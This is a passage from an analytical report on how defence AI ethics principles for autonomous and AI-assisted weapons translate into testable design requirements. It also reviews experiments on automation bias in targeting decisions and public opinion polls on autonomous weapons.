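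Some designs would fail to allow "appropriate" judgement on any honest reading, such as a stop button beside a blank screen with two seconds to press it. But few companies will offer such a design. Most proposals will give the operator some information and some time, and a reviewer will find the word "appropriate" least useful for rejecting these.

### The strongest effect each text could have

On the four-grade scale, with grade 4 for an option refused, most of these texts could in principle have the strongest effect.

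| Text | Strongest possible effect on design | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | An option refused, for weapons that need the senior review; a design changed, for the rest | Exemptions, waivers and an undefined standard |
| Presidential memorandum (June 2026) | A design changed, to make AI controllable | Does not mention judgement over the use of force |
| British policy and weapons annex (2022) | An option refused | Names nobody to refuse it |
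| JSP 936 (2024) | An option refused, if the approving official says no | Ratings assume that safeguards work |
| Weapon review | An option refused | Asks only whether the weapon is lawful |
| UN mandate (November 2026) | None yet | States have still to agree on any rules |

The directive deserves the most weight because it identifies the officials, lists what they must verify and states what happens if they do not approve. The British annex is worded just as strongly, but a project team could get far into its work without meeting anyone responsible for enforcing it. For decision-support systems, JSP 936 is the stronger text, since the directive probably does not apply to them.

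None of this shows how the rules have affected weapon design. Suppose one company redesigns an attack drone so that an operator must select every vehicle, to avoid the senior review. A second company had always planned to have an operator select each vehicle, because its customers did not trust the software. The directive changed only the first design, but its wording would not reveal this, and the reviewers would have no file on either drone. An absence of refusals is just as hard to interpret, because companies may have stopped proposing weapons they expected officials to reject, or officials may have approved everything they saw. To distinguish these cases, we would need to know what the engineers planned before they learned of the rule and why they changed their plans.

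## Turning responsibility and understanding into engineering requirements

A defence AI principle can change a weapon's design only after someone turns it into a requirement that engineers can build to and testers can use to pass or fail a system. The British principle that relevant people must "appropriately" understand a system is not yet such a requirement.

For example, a loitering munition might search for rocket launchers and need its operator's approval before it dives. Its designers could turn the principle of understanding into a requirement in four steps (the figures are invented).

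1. Identify the decision. The operator must decide whether the vehicle is a rocket launcher and whether the attack would kill anyone nearby.
2. List what the operator needs. She needs a picture of the vehicle and its surroundings that is never more than three seconds out of date, and at least ten seconds to study it.
3. Specify the behaviour. The munition sends the pictures and does not dive until the ten seconds have passed and the operator has confirmed the target.
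4. Define failure. Testers repeat the attack over a weak radio link, and the munition fails if it ever dives on an old picture or without confirmation.

The principle does not specify ten seconds rather than three, and only experiments with operators could show which is enough. But once the team has written down a number, a supplier can fail to meet it.

The requirement also has to be set early. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* advises programme managers to address its design precepts at design reviews, including the critical design review, when a team settles the details before building. A requirement added later will probably become an instruction in the operators' manual rather than part of the design.

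### Features that engineers can build

Several features already available to designers could support responsibility or understanding. Each has a military drawback, which helps explain why a project team might leave it out.

| Feature | Principle it mainly serves | What would fail the test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and target class | Responsibility | The munition attacks outside the area, after the deadline, or attacks a type of object not on its list | Shorter reach and more missed targets |
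| Abort and fallback behaviour | Responsibility | Testers cut the link and the munition dives without confirmation | Jamming can cancel attacks |
| Displays of confidence and missing data | Understanding | The screen presents an old picture as a current one | Radio capacity, which jamming reduces, and the operator's time |
| Enforced pauses | Both | The weapon fires before the time is up or after the operator skips a step | Speed |
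| Logs of who decided what | Responsibility | Investigators cannot establish who set the search area | Little in flight, but an enemy may capture the data |

Limits on where and for how long a weapon operates let a person judge the area when nobody can yet judge the particular target. They matter for loitering munitions because AI in the targeting functions of these weapons seems to have made it much less certain when and where they use force, as the ICRC (2023) noted on its blog. The right time limit depends on the weapon. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* explains that how long a munition stays in the air depends on its sensors and the kind of target. A munition that waits for a radar to switch on may need hours, during which the officer's knowledge of the area goes out of date.

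A boundary on a map restrains the munition only while its navigation works. If jamming shifts its estimated position by two kilometres, the munition can attack a village outside the area while its software records that it stayed inside. Engineers could make it stop searching once its possible position error means it might be outside the boundary, but this would make it least useful in the areas with the heaviest jamming.

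Abort behaviour poses a similar problem. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy at West Point, describes a loitering munition that loses its radio link and then its satellite navigation. Its software responds correctly by reducing its "permission state", the set of actions it may take without fresh human input. Choosing the right response is harder when one signal improves, for example when the radio link returns intermittently. The institute warns that under heavy jamming, an enemy can target the permission state itself. If the software restores every permission at the first clean signal, an enemy could jam the munition, stop, and then feed it a false position. A designer could require thirty seconds of steady readings or a new confirmation from the operator, but either would also slow the munition's recovery from ordinary jamming.

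Civilian engineers already write testable requirements for abort functions. iTeh's *Aerospace series*, a summary of a draft European standard on ending drone flights, describes ground and flight tests with pass/fail criteria. The draft leaves out IT security, but a weapon designer would have to include it, because an enemy who learned to send the abort signal could bring down munitions in flight.

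A narrower kind of abort is triggered only by things the weapon must never hit. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) describes a proposal called MinAI, for "minimally just AI", under which software in an ordinary weapon would recognise a red cross and divert the strike, or stop an anti-aircraft missile from hitting an airliner. This is much easier than teaching a machine which attacks are right, since it only has to recognise a short list of forbidden targets. But an enemy can paint a red cross on a rocket launcher. Although that would be a war crime, armed groups in Iraq and Afghanistan have turned ambulances into bombs, so designers should expect it.

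Some experimental software already enforces pauses. Allied IMPACT, a research system that lets one person direct many uncrewed vehicles, takes the operator through nine steps based on the law of armed conflict before a weapon can fire. A tester can easily check that nobody can skip a step. But the scene keeps changing during a pause. A lorry at 60 kilometres an hour covers 167 metres in ten seconds, so the operator needs a picture that keeps updating while she thinks. With a ship's missile defences, the pause should come before the crew turns on the automatic mode.

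A log has to record more than the final approval. A log that shows only that an operator pressed "confirm" at 14:32 makes it easier to blame her but explains very little. Investigators also need to know who set the search area, who accepted the test results, which version of the software was running, and what the operator's screen showed and for how long. Allied IMPACT includes a module that records how data changed and who changed it. Logging barely reduces a weapon's speed or range, so a ministry has little justification for leaving it out. It also changes what the weapon does less than any other feature in the table, since even a perfect log does not alter how a drone attacks.

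### Wrongful attacks in a search area

Now let the munition search without asking anyone, and suppose the officer who launches it can set only the area. The expected number of wrongful engagements is

A × c × m

where A is the area in square kilometres, c is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre that look like launchers, and m is the share of them that the software misidentifies. With an area of 25 km², 2 look-alikes per km² and a misidentification rate of 1%, the result is 25 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.5. Cutting the area to 5 km² reduces it to 0.1.

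These are averages over many missions and assume that the officer sends enough munitions to attack everything the software identifies. A single munition can dive only once. If there is no launcher in the area and the errors are independent, its chance of attacking a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, in the larger area and 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, in the smaller one.

The smaller area looks five times safer, but a munition searching only that area may miss the launcher. Suppose a single launcher is equally likely to be anywhere in the 25 km², and the munitions always destroy it if it is in the area they search.

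| Search area | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of destroying the launcher | Wrongful engagements per launcher destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 km² | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 5 km² picked at random | 0.1 | 20% | 0.5 |
| 5 km² picked after reconnaissance | 0.1 | 80% | 0.125 |

An officer who picks the smaller area at random does less harm on each mission, but no less per launcher destroyed. If he keeps sending munitions until he finds the launcher, the harm adds up to what it would have been without the limit. The limit helps when somebody knows where the launcher probably is, or which part of the area has few civilian vehicles. Engineers can build a feature for drawing a box on a map, but its benefit depends mostly on what the person drawing the box knows.

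The calculation also assumes that the munition examines each look-alike only once, but one that circles for an hour may examine the same lorry ten times. If every look added an independent 1% risk, each lorry's risk would rise to nearly 10%, and the expected number of wrongful engagements in the larger area would rise from 0.5 to about 4.8. In practice, software that classifies a lorry correctly once will often do so again, so the true figure should lie between the two. A designer could also require a second sensor to agree. If that sensor wrongly confirmed one in ten of the first sensor's mistakes, the expected number of wrongful engagements would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, though some real launchers would escape because the sensors disagreed about them.

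### What a clean test record establishes

All of these results depend on the misidentification rate, which somebody has to measure. Suppose testers show the munition 300 civilian look-alikes and it misidentifies none. The rate could still be above zero. To find how high it might plausibly be, we look for the rate p at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives a p of about 0.0099. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this limit. One failure in the 300 trials would raise it to about 1.6%.

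The munition in the example had a misidentification rate of 1%, which led to an average of half a wrongful engagement per mission over 25 km². So a weapon could pass 300 trials without a mistake and still hit a civilian vehicle once every two missions on average. To show that it would do so less than once in a hundred missions, testers would have to show a misidentification rate below 0.02%, which would take about 15,000 trials without a mistake.

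The trials must also be independent. Three hundred pictures of the same lorry on one afternoon are little more than a single trial. If the testers photographed 30 vehicles ten times each, it is safest to count 30 trials, which would show only that the rate is below about 10%.

Test results also depend on which conditions the testers tried. A clean record in a dry training area in daylight is weak evidence of how the system will perform in a wet farming district at dusk. Testing four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain and two kinds of camouflage in every combination, with 300 trials each, would take 7,200 trials, and this list of conditions is still very short. Devitt and colleagues note that the full table of conditions and correct responses for an AI system is too large for engineers ever to write out, and that an enemy can aim interference at the recognition software itself. The statistics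 apply only if the vehicles in the war resemble those in the trials, but an enemy will look for disguises that the testers missed.

Simulation makes thousands of trials affordable, and it is often the only practical way to run that many on recognition software. But it measures performance on simulated vehicles, so someone has to show that the software makes mistakes on them as often as it does on real ones.

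A software update weakens the evidence again. If engineers retrain the recognition software because it confuses combine harvesters with launchers, they may fix that error but also change how the software classifies lorries. The 300 clean trials were of the earlier version. The engineers can run recorded pictures through the new version, which is quick and will catch many problems, but if they used some of those pictures to retrain it, good results on them prove little. Directive 3000.09 calls for weapons with AI to be quick to reprogram and for new tests after a change, and in the middle of a war these two demands will conflict. A ministry could resolve this by limiting an updated weapon to a small area until new trials support a larger one. Commanders would then have less ground on which they could use the weapon each time the engineers improved the software.

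Testing is much better at establishing that simple safeguards work. Engineers can program a munition to turn back at a boundary, or break off its attack when the link fails, using ordinary code without machine learning, because these responses depend on a few measurable conditions. This favours putting safeguards outside the learned part of the system. If the recognition software mistakes a school bus for a launcher, a map boundary still stops the munition from attacking it, provided the bus is outside the boundary and the navigation works.

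### Confidence scores and explanations

A display of confidence seems the obvious way to serve the principle of understanding, but the usual score can mislead. Many recognition programs compute a raw score z for each type of object they know, then convert the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. The figure for each type is

e^z for that type ÷ the sum of e^z over all the types

A program trained to recognise only launchers, lorries and tanks might be shown a combine harvester and give raw scores of 4, 1 and 0.5. The formula converts these into about 93% for a launcher, 5% for a lorry and 3% for a tank. Before rounding, the three figures must add up to 100% because the program has no option for "none of these". The operator sees a launcher at 93% and cannot tell that the program was never trained to recognise harvesters.

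Devitt and colleagues therefore distinguish how likely the label is to be right from whether the program's set of labels includes the right one at all. They point out that engineers must derive the second kind of confidence by means other than the softmax output. A requirement could oblige the system to report both, and testers could check this by showing it objects absent from its training data. Devitt and colleagues say that conveying several kinds of uncertainty without overwhelming the operator is an unsolved problem.

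More information can also make decisions worse. According to Devitt and colleagues, some openness about what a system is doing seems to help operators, but too much can reduce their performance. They also say that some explanations make people less sceptical and increase automation bias. Even a true explanation can do this. If a system mistakes a farm lorry for a launcher and gives "long tubes on the rear deck" as the reason, the operator will probably look for long tubes, find the lorry's irrigation pipes, and feel reassured.

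The USS Vincennes case shows that correct data on a screen may not be enough to prevent a misidentification. Devitt and colleagues recount that the ship's computer had recorded that the Iranian airliner was sending a civilian signal and climbing. Several of the crew remembered a military signal, and some reported that the aircraft was descending. A designer might therefore require the display to show evidence against an identification as prominently as evidence for it. Experiments would be needed to test whether operators would act on that evidence.

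### Methods for finding the right requirements

A team has to decide which of these features its system needs. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) finds that ethical discussion still does not adequately cover specific military applications and relies mainly on civilian approaches. Several groups have tried to supply methods for military projects.

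The British one is a set of question cards. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024), the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm, put the work out to tender in spring 2024. A team from King's College London won the contract with a partner, Compass Ethics. The team conducted hundreds of interviews to develop the cards, according to King's College London's *Journey tree*.

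Some cards come close to specifying design features. King's College London's *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development* lists ways to turn a system on and off, conditions under which it may act autonomously, and ways for a person to override it. It also calls for systems to recognise when they should consult a person. A project team could turn each of these into a requirement. King's College London's *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development* is vaguer. It includes the question of how much understanding is enough for each role and refers the reader to another card, though it does suggest giving operators a summary of the risks where a full explanation would overwhelm them. Both cards carry a notice that they are meant to prompt discussion, not replace a formal risk assessment. A team that discusses them has added a procedure, but the weapon changes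 only if someone then writes a requirement.

Australia's method asks for more paperwork, and some of it could bind a supplier. It came out of a workshop in Canberra in 2019, which 104 people from 45 organisations attended, and does not represent official policy. Devitt and colleagues sort the issues under five questions:

- Who is responsible for the AI?
- How do people control it?
- How can they trust it?
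- How can they use it lawfully?
- How do they record its actions?

The method has three tools. A checklist asks developers to describe the military setting, the decisions the AI supports and how it works with its operators. A risk matrix lists each ethical risk with an action, a deadline and a named person. For larger projects above a certain level of ethical risk, the contractor also writes a legal and ethical assurance plan, which can be used in the weapon review. The matrix is useful because it assigns each unsolved problem to someone while engineers can still change the design. But that person can close a risk by promising to train the operators instead of having engineers rebuild the screen, and the matrix would look equally complete either way.

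A similar idea lies behind *Responsible by Design* (2025), by GC REAIM, an international commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up and whose members include Horowitz and van den Hoven. The commission wants developers to build in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage, and armed forces to do the same in their own institutions. One of its principles is that engineers must build AI systems so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". Read literally, this puts the whole burden on operators, even though the designers or the officials who accepted the tests may be at fault. The commission also calls for training and for features that strengthen understanding, which is more helpful because it at least requires others to put the operator in a position to decide.

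Devitt and colleagues reproduce a scheme that Australia presented at the UN talks in 2019. It divides control of a weapon into nine stages, from the legal framework through design, testing, training and the limits on each use to a review after the attack. People make decisions at every stage, and early decisions restrict later ones. If the designers leave out a time limit, for example, the commander cannot set one. The scheme could help a ministry use strong control at one stage to hide weak control at another, since having nine opportunities for human control does not guarantee a good decision about which vehicle the weapon hits.

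### Trials on real projects

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of ethics work on an actual product, Athena AI, Australian software that warns operators about people and objects they must not attack. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios involving hard decisions on limited intelligence. Philosophers, lawyers and specialists in human performance then worked out how the law and the rules of engagement might be expressed in code. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also kept a risk matrix and revisited it at every milestone.

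The software looks for signs of surrender or injury, protected symbols and non-combatants. It shows the user its confidence levels and the probability of blast damage. Each neural network comes with a record of its training data, its results on video not used in training, and the standard it had to meet. Roberson and colleagues say the team also added to the AI's training to reduce ethical risk. On the four-grade scale, this is a design change, which most ethics exercises do not achieve.

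It is less clear how much the method contributed. Athena's purpose was to protect people from unlawful attack, and "improved ethical decision making" was one of its performance measures from the start. A team building an ordinary targeting program might have followed the same steps and changed much less. The Athena project was a trial of the method's tools, but some of those tools also grew out of it. Bornstein worked for the company, and Kate Devitt co-wrote both the method and the article about Athena. They report no test results, and independent evaluation was still under way.

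Athena's tests would also need to cover the risk that an operator who gets used to warnings will read the absence of one as permission to fire. If the software misses a wounded man behind a wall, the lack of a warning could be worse than having no software at all.

In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) report what they call the first formal application of the Australian method. They applied it to an imagined command system modelled on Allied IMPACT, which one operator used in a 2018 exercise to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles that would normally need about 68 people. The study had the equivalent of one full-time worker for about three months.

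In their study of an imagined system, Gaetjens and colleagues found problems that a checklist for a single weapon might miss. The system could monitor an operator's voice and eye movements and show her less information when she was under strain. That might help her concentrate, but it might also hide a fact she needed, and they ask what this would mean for holding her accountable. The system also offers a fixed menu of plans, so an operator might see a better option and have no way to choose it. Because several countries built its parts without fully disclosing how they worked, testing every interaction would be extremely difficult or impossible.

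Gaetjens and colleagues turned these problems into recommendations and seven scenarios for future designers. Their study gives no evidence that anyone changed a system as a result, and Allied IMPACT was a research project that nobody intended to deploy. The trial shows that the method can be used to find good questions with few resources, but it doesn't show that engineers will act on the answers.

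British evidence comes from Kainos, a software contractor that worked with Dstl on experimental projects at the Defence AI Centre. Its teams held workshops on ethics and harm at the start of each project and returned to them later, using the five British principles as the agenda. Kainos reports that the workshops influenced test strategies and the point at which a person intervenes, and led to model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's purpose, data and limits. Moving that point would change a system's design, but a model card only adds a document. Kainos's account makes it plausible that the principles changed some British designs, but gives no way to check, because it doesn't name a project or describe a system before and after the workshop. Kainos also had an interest in presenting its work as a success.

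None of the three accounts mentions a team that abandoned a concept. The projects may have been harmless enough to continue, but a team that runs the method itself is also unlikely to cancel its own project.

### Choices that the principles leave open

Writing requirements forces a team to choose between principles. Participants in the Canberra workshop noticed that existing sets of principles could conflict, which is one reason Devitt and colleagues offered questions instead of another set. King's College London's *How do we balance or choose between competing Principles?*, from the British card team, deals with this problem, and Kainos says participants in its workshops discussed such trade-offs.

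Suppose a ministry can buy either of two recognition programs for the munition, and an operator will confirm each target. Program A misidentifies 1% of civilian look-alikes, but nobody can explain its mistakes. Program B misidentifies 2% but highlights the features it relied on. Over 25 km², A makes an average of 0.5 mistakes and B makes 1. If operators catch 10% of A's mistakes and 60% of B's, A leads to an average of 0.45 wrongful engagements and B to 0.4. If they catch only 40% of B's mistakes, B's average rises to 0.6.

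Experiments could show which of these figures is right, but not whether to choose A or B if A proved slightly safer while B let the operator understand what she was approving. The reliability requirement would favour A. B would better meet the requirement for understanding, and also the one for responsibility if it is unfair to blame someone for approving a label she had no means of questioning. Gaetjens and colleagues lean towards B when they suggest that a less efficient algorithm may sometimes be better if it fits more closely with how people ought to decide. But a family living in the search area might reasonably prefer A if it were even slightly safer.

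The British principles don't specify whether reliability or understanding takes priority, or how many wrongful engagements are acceptable. A test can't have a pass mark without that number. If no minister or senior official sets it, an engineer will have to, perhaps by basing it on what the software can already achieve.

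## Experiments and surveys on how people judge machine recommendations

A defence ministry choosing between a recognition program that provides explanations for its answers and one that makes fewer mistakes needs to know how many of each program's mistakes an operator will catch. Researchers have tried to measure this by asking people to identify a target, showing them a machine's answer and recording whether they change their minds. People can err by accepting a machine's bad advice, which is called automation bias, or by rejecting good advice because a machine gave it, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

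### Decisions to kill on random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments framed as drone warfare. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion, which agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer at random. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had warned participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said that it was fallible.

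When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment changed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The 423 participants in the second experiment, which ran online, changed their identification in 67.3% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. In 61.9% of disagreements in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second, participants also reversed the decision about firing that their first answer implied. They almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed, so the loss of accuracy over all trials was only about half as large.

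The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their identifications in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid, so using a plain screen in a headquarters would probably offer little protection against this influence.

It is understandable that some participants deferred to the robot. Participants never learned whether an answer was right, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.8 against 2.9 out of 5). Those who changed their first answer had been only about 50% confident in it, compared with about 66% for those who kept it. Someone who is unsure and has good reason to think an adviser knows better should defer. The participants' mistake was to think so highly of a robot that had given them no evidence of its ability and contradicted them half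 the time.

They also could not recheck the target, because the symbol had disappeared. This made them more like a commander who receives a recommendation and a confidence score without the underlying images than a drone operator who can look at the vehicle again.

### Advice that people could check

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, either an AI or a human analyst offered a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

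People with the least background in AI switched their answers after about 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence, since people with a little knowledge of AI may learn what it can do before they learn where it fails. But these rates include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure how readily people took advice, not how often it misled them. The sample also included few experts, as only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

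Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, a statistical model predicted that cadets would follow the AI's wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0–21.3%). The model adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI.

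Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it. The difference could also have other causes. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were all American, while the public came from nine countries. And 55% of the invited cadets did not finish the survey, so those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

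### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew dismissed correct data from the ship's computer. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and members of the public in 45.1%, and conclude that this error was much more common than following wrong advice.

That conclusion is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But each of the 236 cadets played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so we would expect about 524 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind. The analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet was right, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the answer. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that a participant who does not switch may simply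 be confident in the first answer. The comparison shows no sign of a difference between cadets and civilians in how often they resist good advice, but it is a poor measure of how often either group does so.

People may resist a machine's advice more when it is openly moral. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often questioned whether the robot understood morality at all. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and another thought the robot useful for intelligence but not for advice. Nobody who had the robot adviser reported following it blindly. But these are self-reports, and people can be swayed by advice without noticing.

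Distrusting a machine's moral advice may also do little to protect people from its factual errors. In Holbrook's study, a robot advised people on whether a place contained enemies or civilians, and most of those who accepted its answer then fired or held fire accordingly. An officer who refuses on principle to take moral advice from a computer could still kill a lorry driver because the computer had mislabelled the lorry as a rocket launcher.

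### How many errors reviewers catch

To catch a wrong recommendation, a reviewer must judge the target correctly and then stick to that judgement. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often people did both.

| People tested | Right without advice | Machine errors caught (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | 72% | 30% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, second experiment | 65% | 21% |
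| Kahn and colleagues, public aged 25 or under | 52% | 34% |
| Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets | 77% | 69% |

For the first two rows, the estimate is people's initial accuracy multiplied by the share of disagreements in which they kept their answer. This is probably a little low, because people stuck to right answers more often than to wrong ones. For the last two rows, the estimate is the practice-round score minus the predicted rate of following wrong advice. This is probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit and nothing hid the aircraft.

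These rough estimates are far apart. In the expected-loss example, with the other numbers unchanged, a hurried review is worthwhile if reviewers catch at least about 30% of wrong targets. The cadets would easily reach that rate, but the online participants probably would not.

The public's practice score of 52% is barely better than guessing between two answers. A reviewer with that score would miss almost half of the machine's errors even without automation bias. Reviewers who can't do the task unaided are of little use even if they are sceptical of the machine, though much of the discussion of human oversight is about whether people trust machines too much.

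### What makes review better or worse

Most of the effects Horowitz and Kahn measured were small. In the harder rounds, people were 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answer on an AI's advice. Each additional correct answer in practice made them 1.1 points less likely to switch, so someone with a perfect practice score would switch about 5.5 points less often than someone who got every practice aircraft wrong.

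The first of these results can't be attributed to time pressure alone, because the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden both varied with difficulty. The harder rounds also always came last, when people may have been tired or bored. A ministry therefore can't use this result to choose between time limits of seven and ten seconds.

The effect of workload is even less clear. In all three studies, participants dealt with one target at a time, and the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey. Their task was very different from that of an analyst who reviews targets for a ten-hour shift. Older research on supervisory control examines how one operator oversees several automated systems, and Horowitz and Kahn cite a 2004 paper by Cummings among the earlier work on automation bias. They say this earlier work was often confined to aviation or narrow samples, or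 did not extend to AI.

The description of the adviser influenced cadets, which should concern weapon designers. The experimenters told some participants that their adviser had been extensively tested and others that testing was still under way. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases with the well-tested adviser and 4.6% with the other, while the rates for young civilians barely differed (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets respond to good reasons for confidence. Testing is normally such a reason, but in the experiment chance decided whether the advice was right. The description therefore carried no information about accuracy, yet it influenced cadets more than civilians. If trained officers rely on such descriptions, a weapon's interface should say "extensively tested" only when that is true. The same may apply to confidence scores such as 0.94, although nobody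 in these studies saw a score for an individual target.

People can become worse at catching a machine's errors when the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a supplier halves a program's error rate from 10% to 5%, but operators who used to catch half of the errors now catch only a quarter. The share of recommendations that are wrong and get past the operator then falls by only a quarter, from 5% to 3.75%. The machine in the experiments was wrong about half the time, so reviewers of a good system in service might catch a smaller share of errors than the same people would in a laboratory.

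Explaining a machine's recommendation does not reliably help people judge it. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs make people verify the output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Requiring people to decide before they see the machine's answer would address Wood's worry that a recommendation replaces the analyst's own thinking. We can't tell from these experiments how much it helps, because everyone in them decided first and no group saw the machine's answer straight away. But Holbrook's participants committed to an answer and still abandoned it in most disagreements with the machine, so deciding first is clearly not enough when people have nothing to recheck. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate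 for a set period before they receive advice, or giving advice only when people ask for it. They draw on an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures of this kind reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals.

None of the three studies of target identification used a language model as the adviser. A language model can answer questions and produce arguments for its recommendation, which might expose weak reasoning or persuade a doubtful officer to accept the recommendation.

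### Who people think should decide

Majorities in most polls want people to keep control of killing, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which an American advocacy group commissioned, surveyed 2,200 American adults on 6–8 March. In that poll, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to artificial intelligence systems". When asked whether weapons that use AI could ever be left to "decide on their own when to take a human life", with no person making the final choice, 29% agreed and 57% disagreed.

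The first question is almost impossible to object to, because even a supporter of autonomous weapons could agree on the ground that an officer who chooses the search area has exercised meaningful judgement. The second is more demanding, but it covers only weapons that kill people. Neither question distinguishes a weapon that defends a ship from one that hunts infantry.

Gallup found in 2025 that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When the question supposed that other countries had developed them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. The argument that a country should develop these weapons because its adversaries have them thus persuades many people, although it is weak for most weapons used to attack.

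The five-country chart that Semafor published in June 2026 appears to come from a Public First poll for Politico, because both cover Germany, France, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Public First questioned 2,000 people in each country on 6–9 February, according to Politis' *Western Publics Fear Global War Within Five Years*. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian news report on the results, says that 33% of Germans would let AI systems make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield even if such systems were less transparent, compared with 26% in the other four countries. Between 47% (Germany) and 57% (the UK) wanted people to make those decisions. The reference to transparency probably lowered support for AI, and a question that promised fewer civilian deaths might well have raised it.

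Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a survey experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks affected people's views similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* (Jungherr, 2026) presents a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries and describes the public as surprisingly permissive. That survey covered uses from identifying targets to destroying them autonomously, and people may accept the first while rejecting the second.

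Other objections to autonomous weapons don't depend on error rates. In a 2018 Ipsos poll reported by Human Rights Watch (2019), which campaigns against these weapons, about 61% of respondents opposed them. Of those opponents, 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill because it would "cross a moral line", and 54% said the weapons would be unaccountable. Roughly 40% of everyone polled therefore gave the moral reason. The poll supports Richard Dean's premise that revulsion at autonomous weapons is widespread, but it can't show that the revulsion is justified.

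Many respondents were probably forming an opinion on the spot. In a survey by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, described in Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026), only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about their armed forces' use of AI in the war with Iran. Current events may also influence the answers. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports deep scepticism about military AI in a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 American adults, conducted for a technology think tank in February 2026, while the Pentagon was threatening the AI company Anthropic.

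There is less evidence on what officers think. Kahn and colleagues say that Paul Lushenko's surveys of military samples, one with Robert Sparrow, found trust in AI in theory but a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". The West Point cadets were more positive than young civilians about AI's benefits but more doubtful of its accuracy. Civilians who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points. None of these surveys included the engineers who build targeting systems, who know best how such systems fail.

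### Outside the laboratory

No lives were at stake in these experiments, and the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course marks. Holbrook's participants said they took the task seriously, and they were more reluctant to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which suggests that they did. But Holbrook and colleagues say that the task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble military procedure, and that the participants were not experts.

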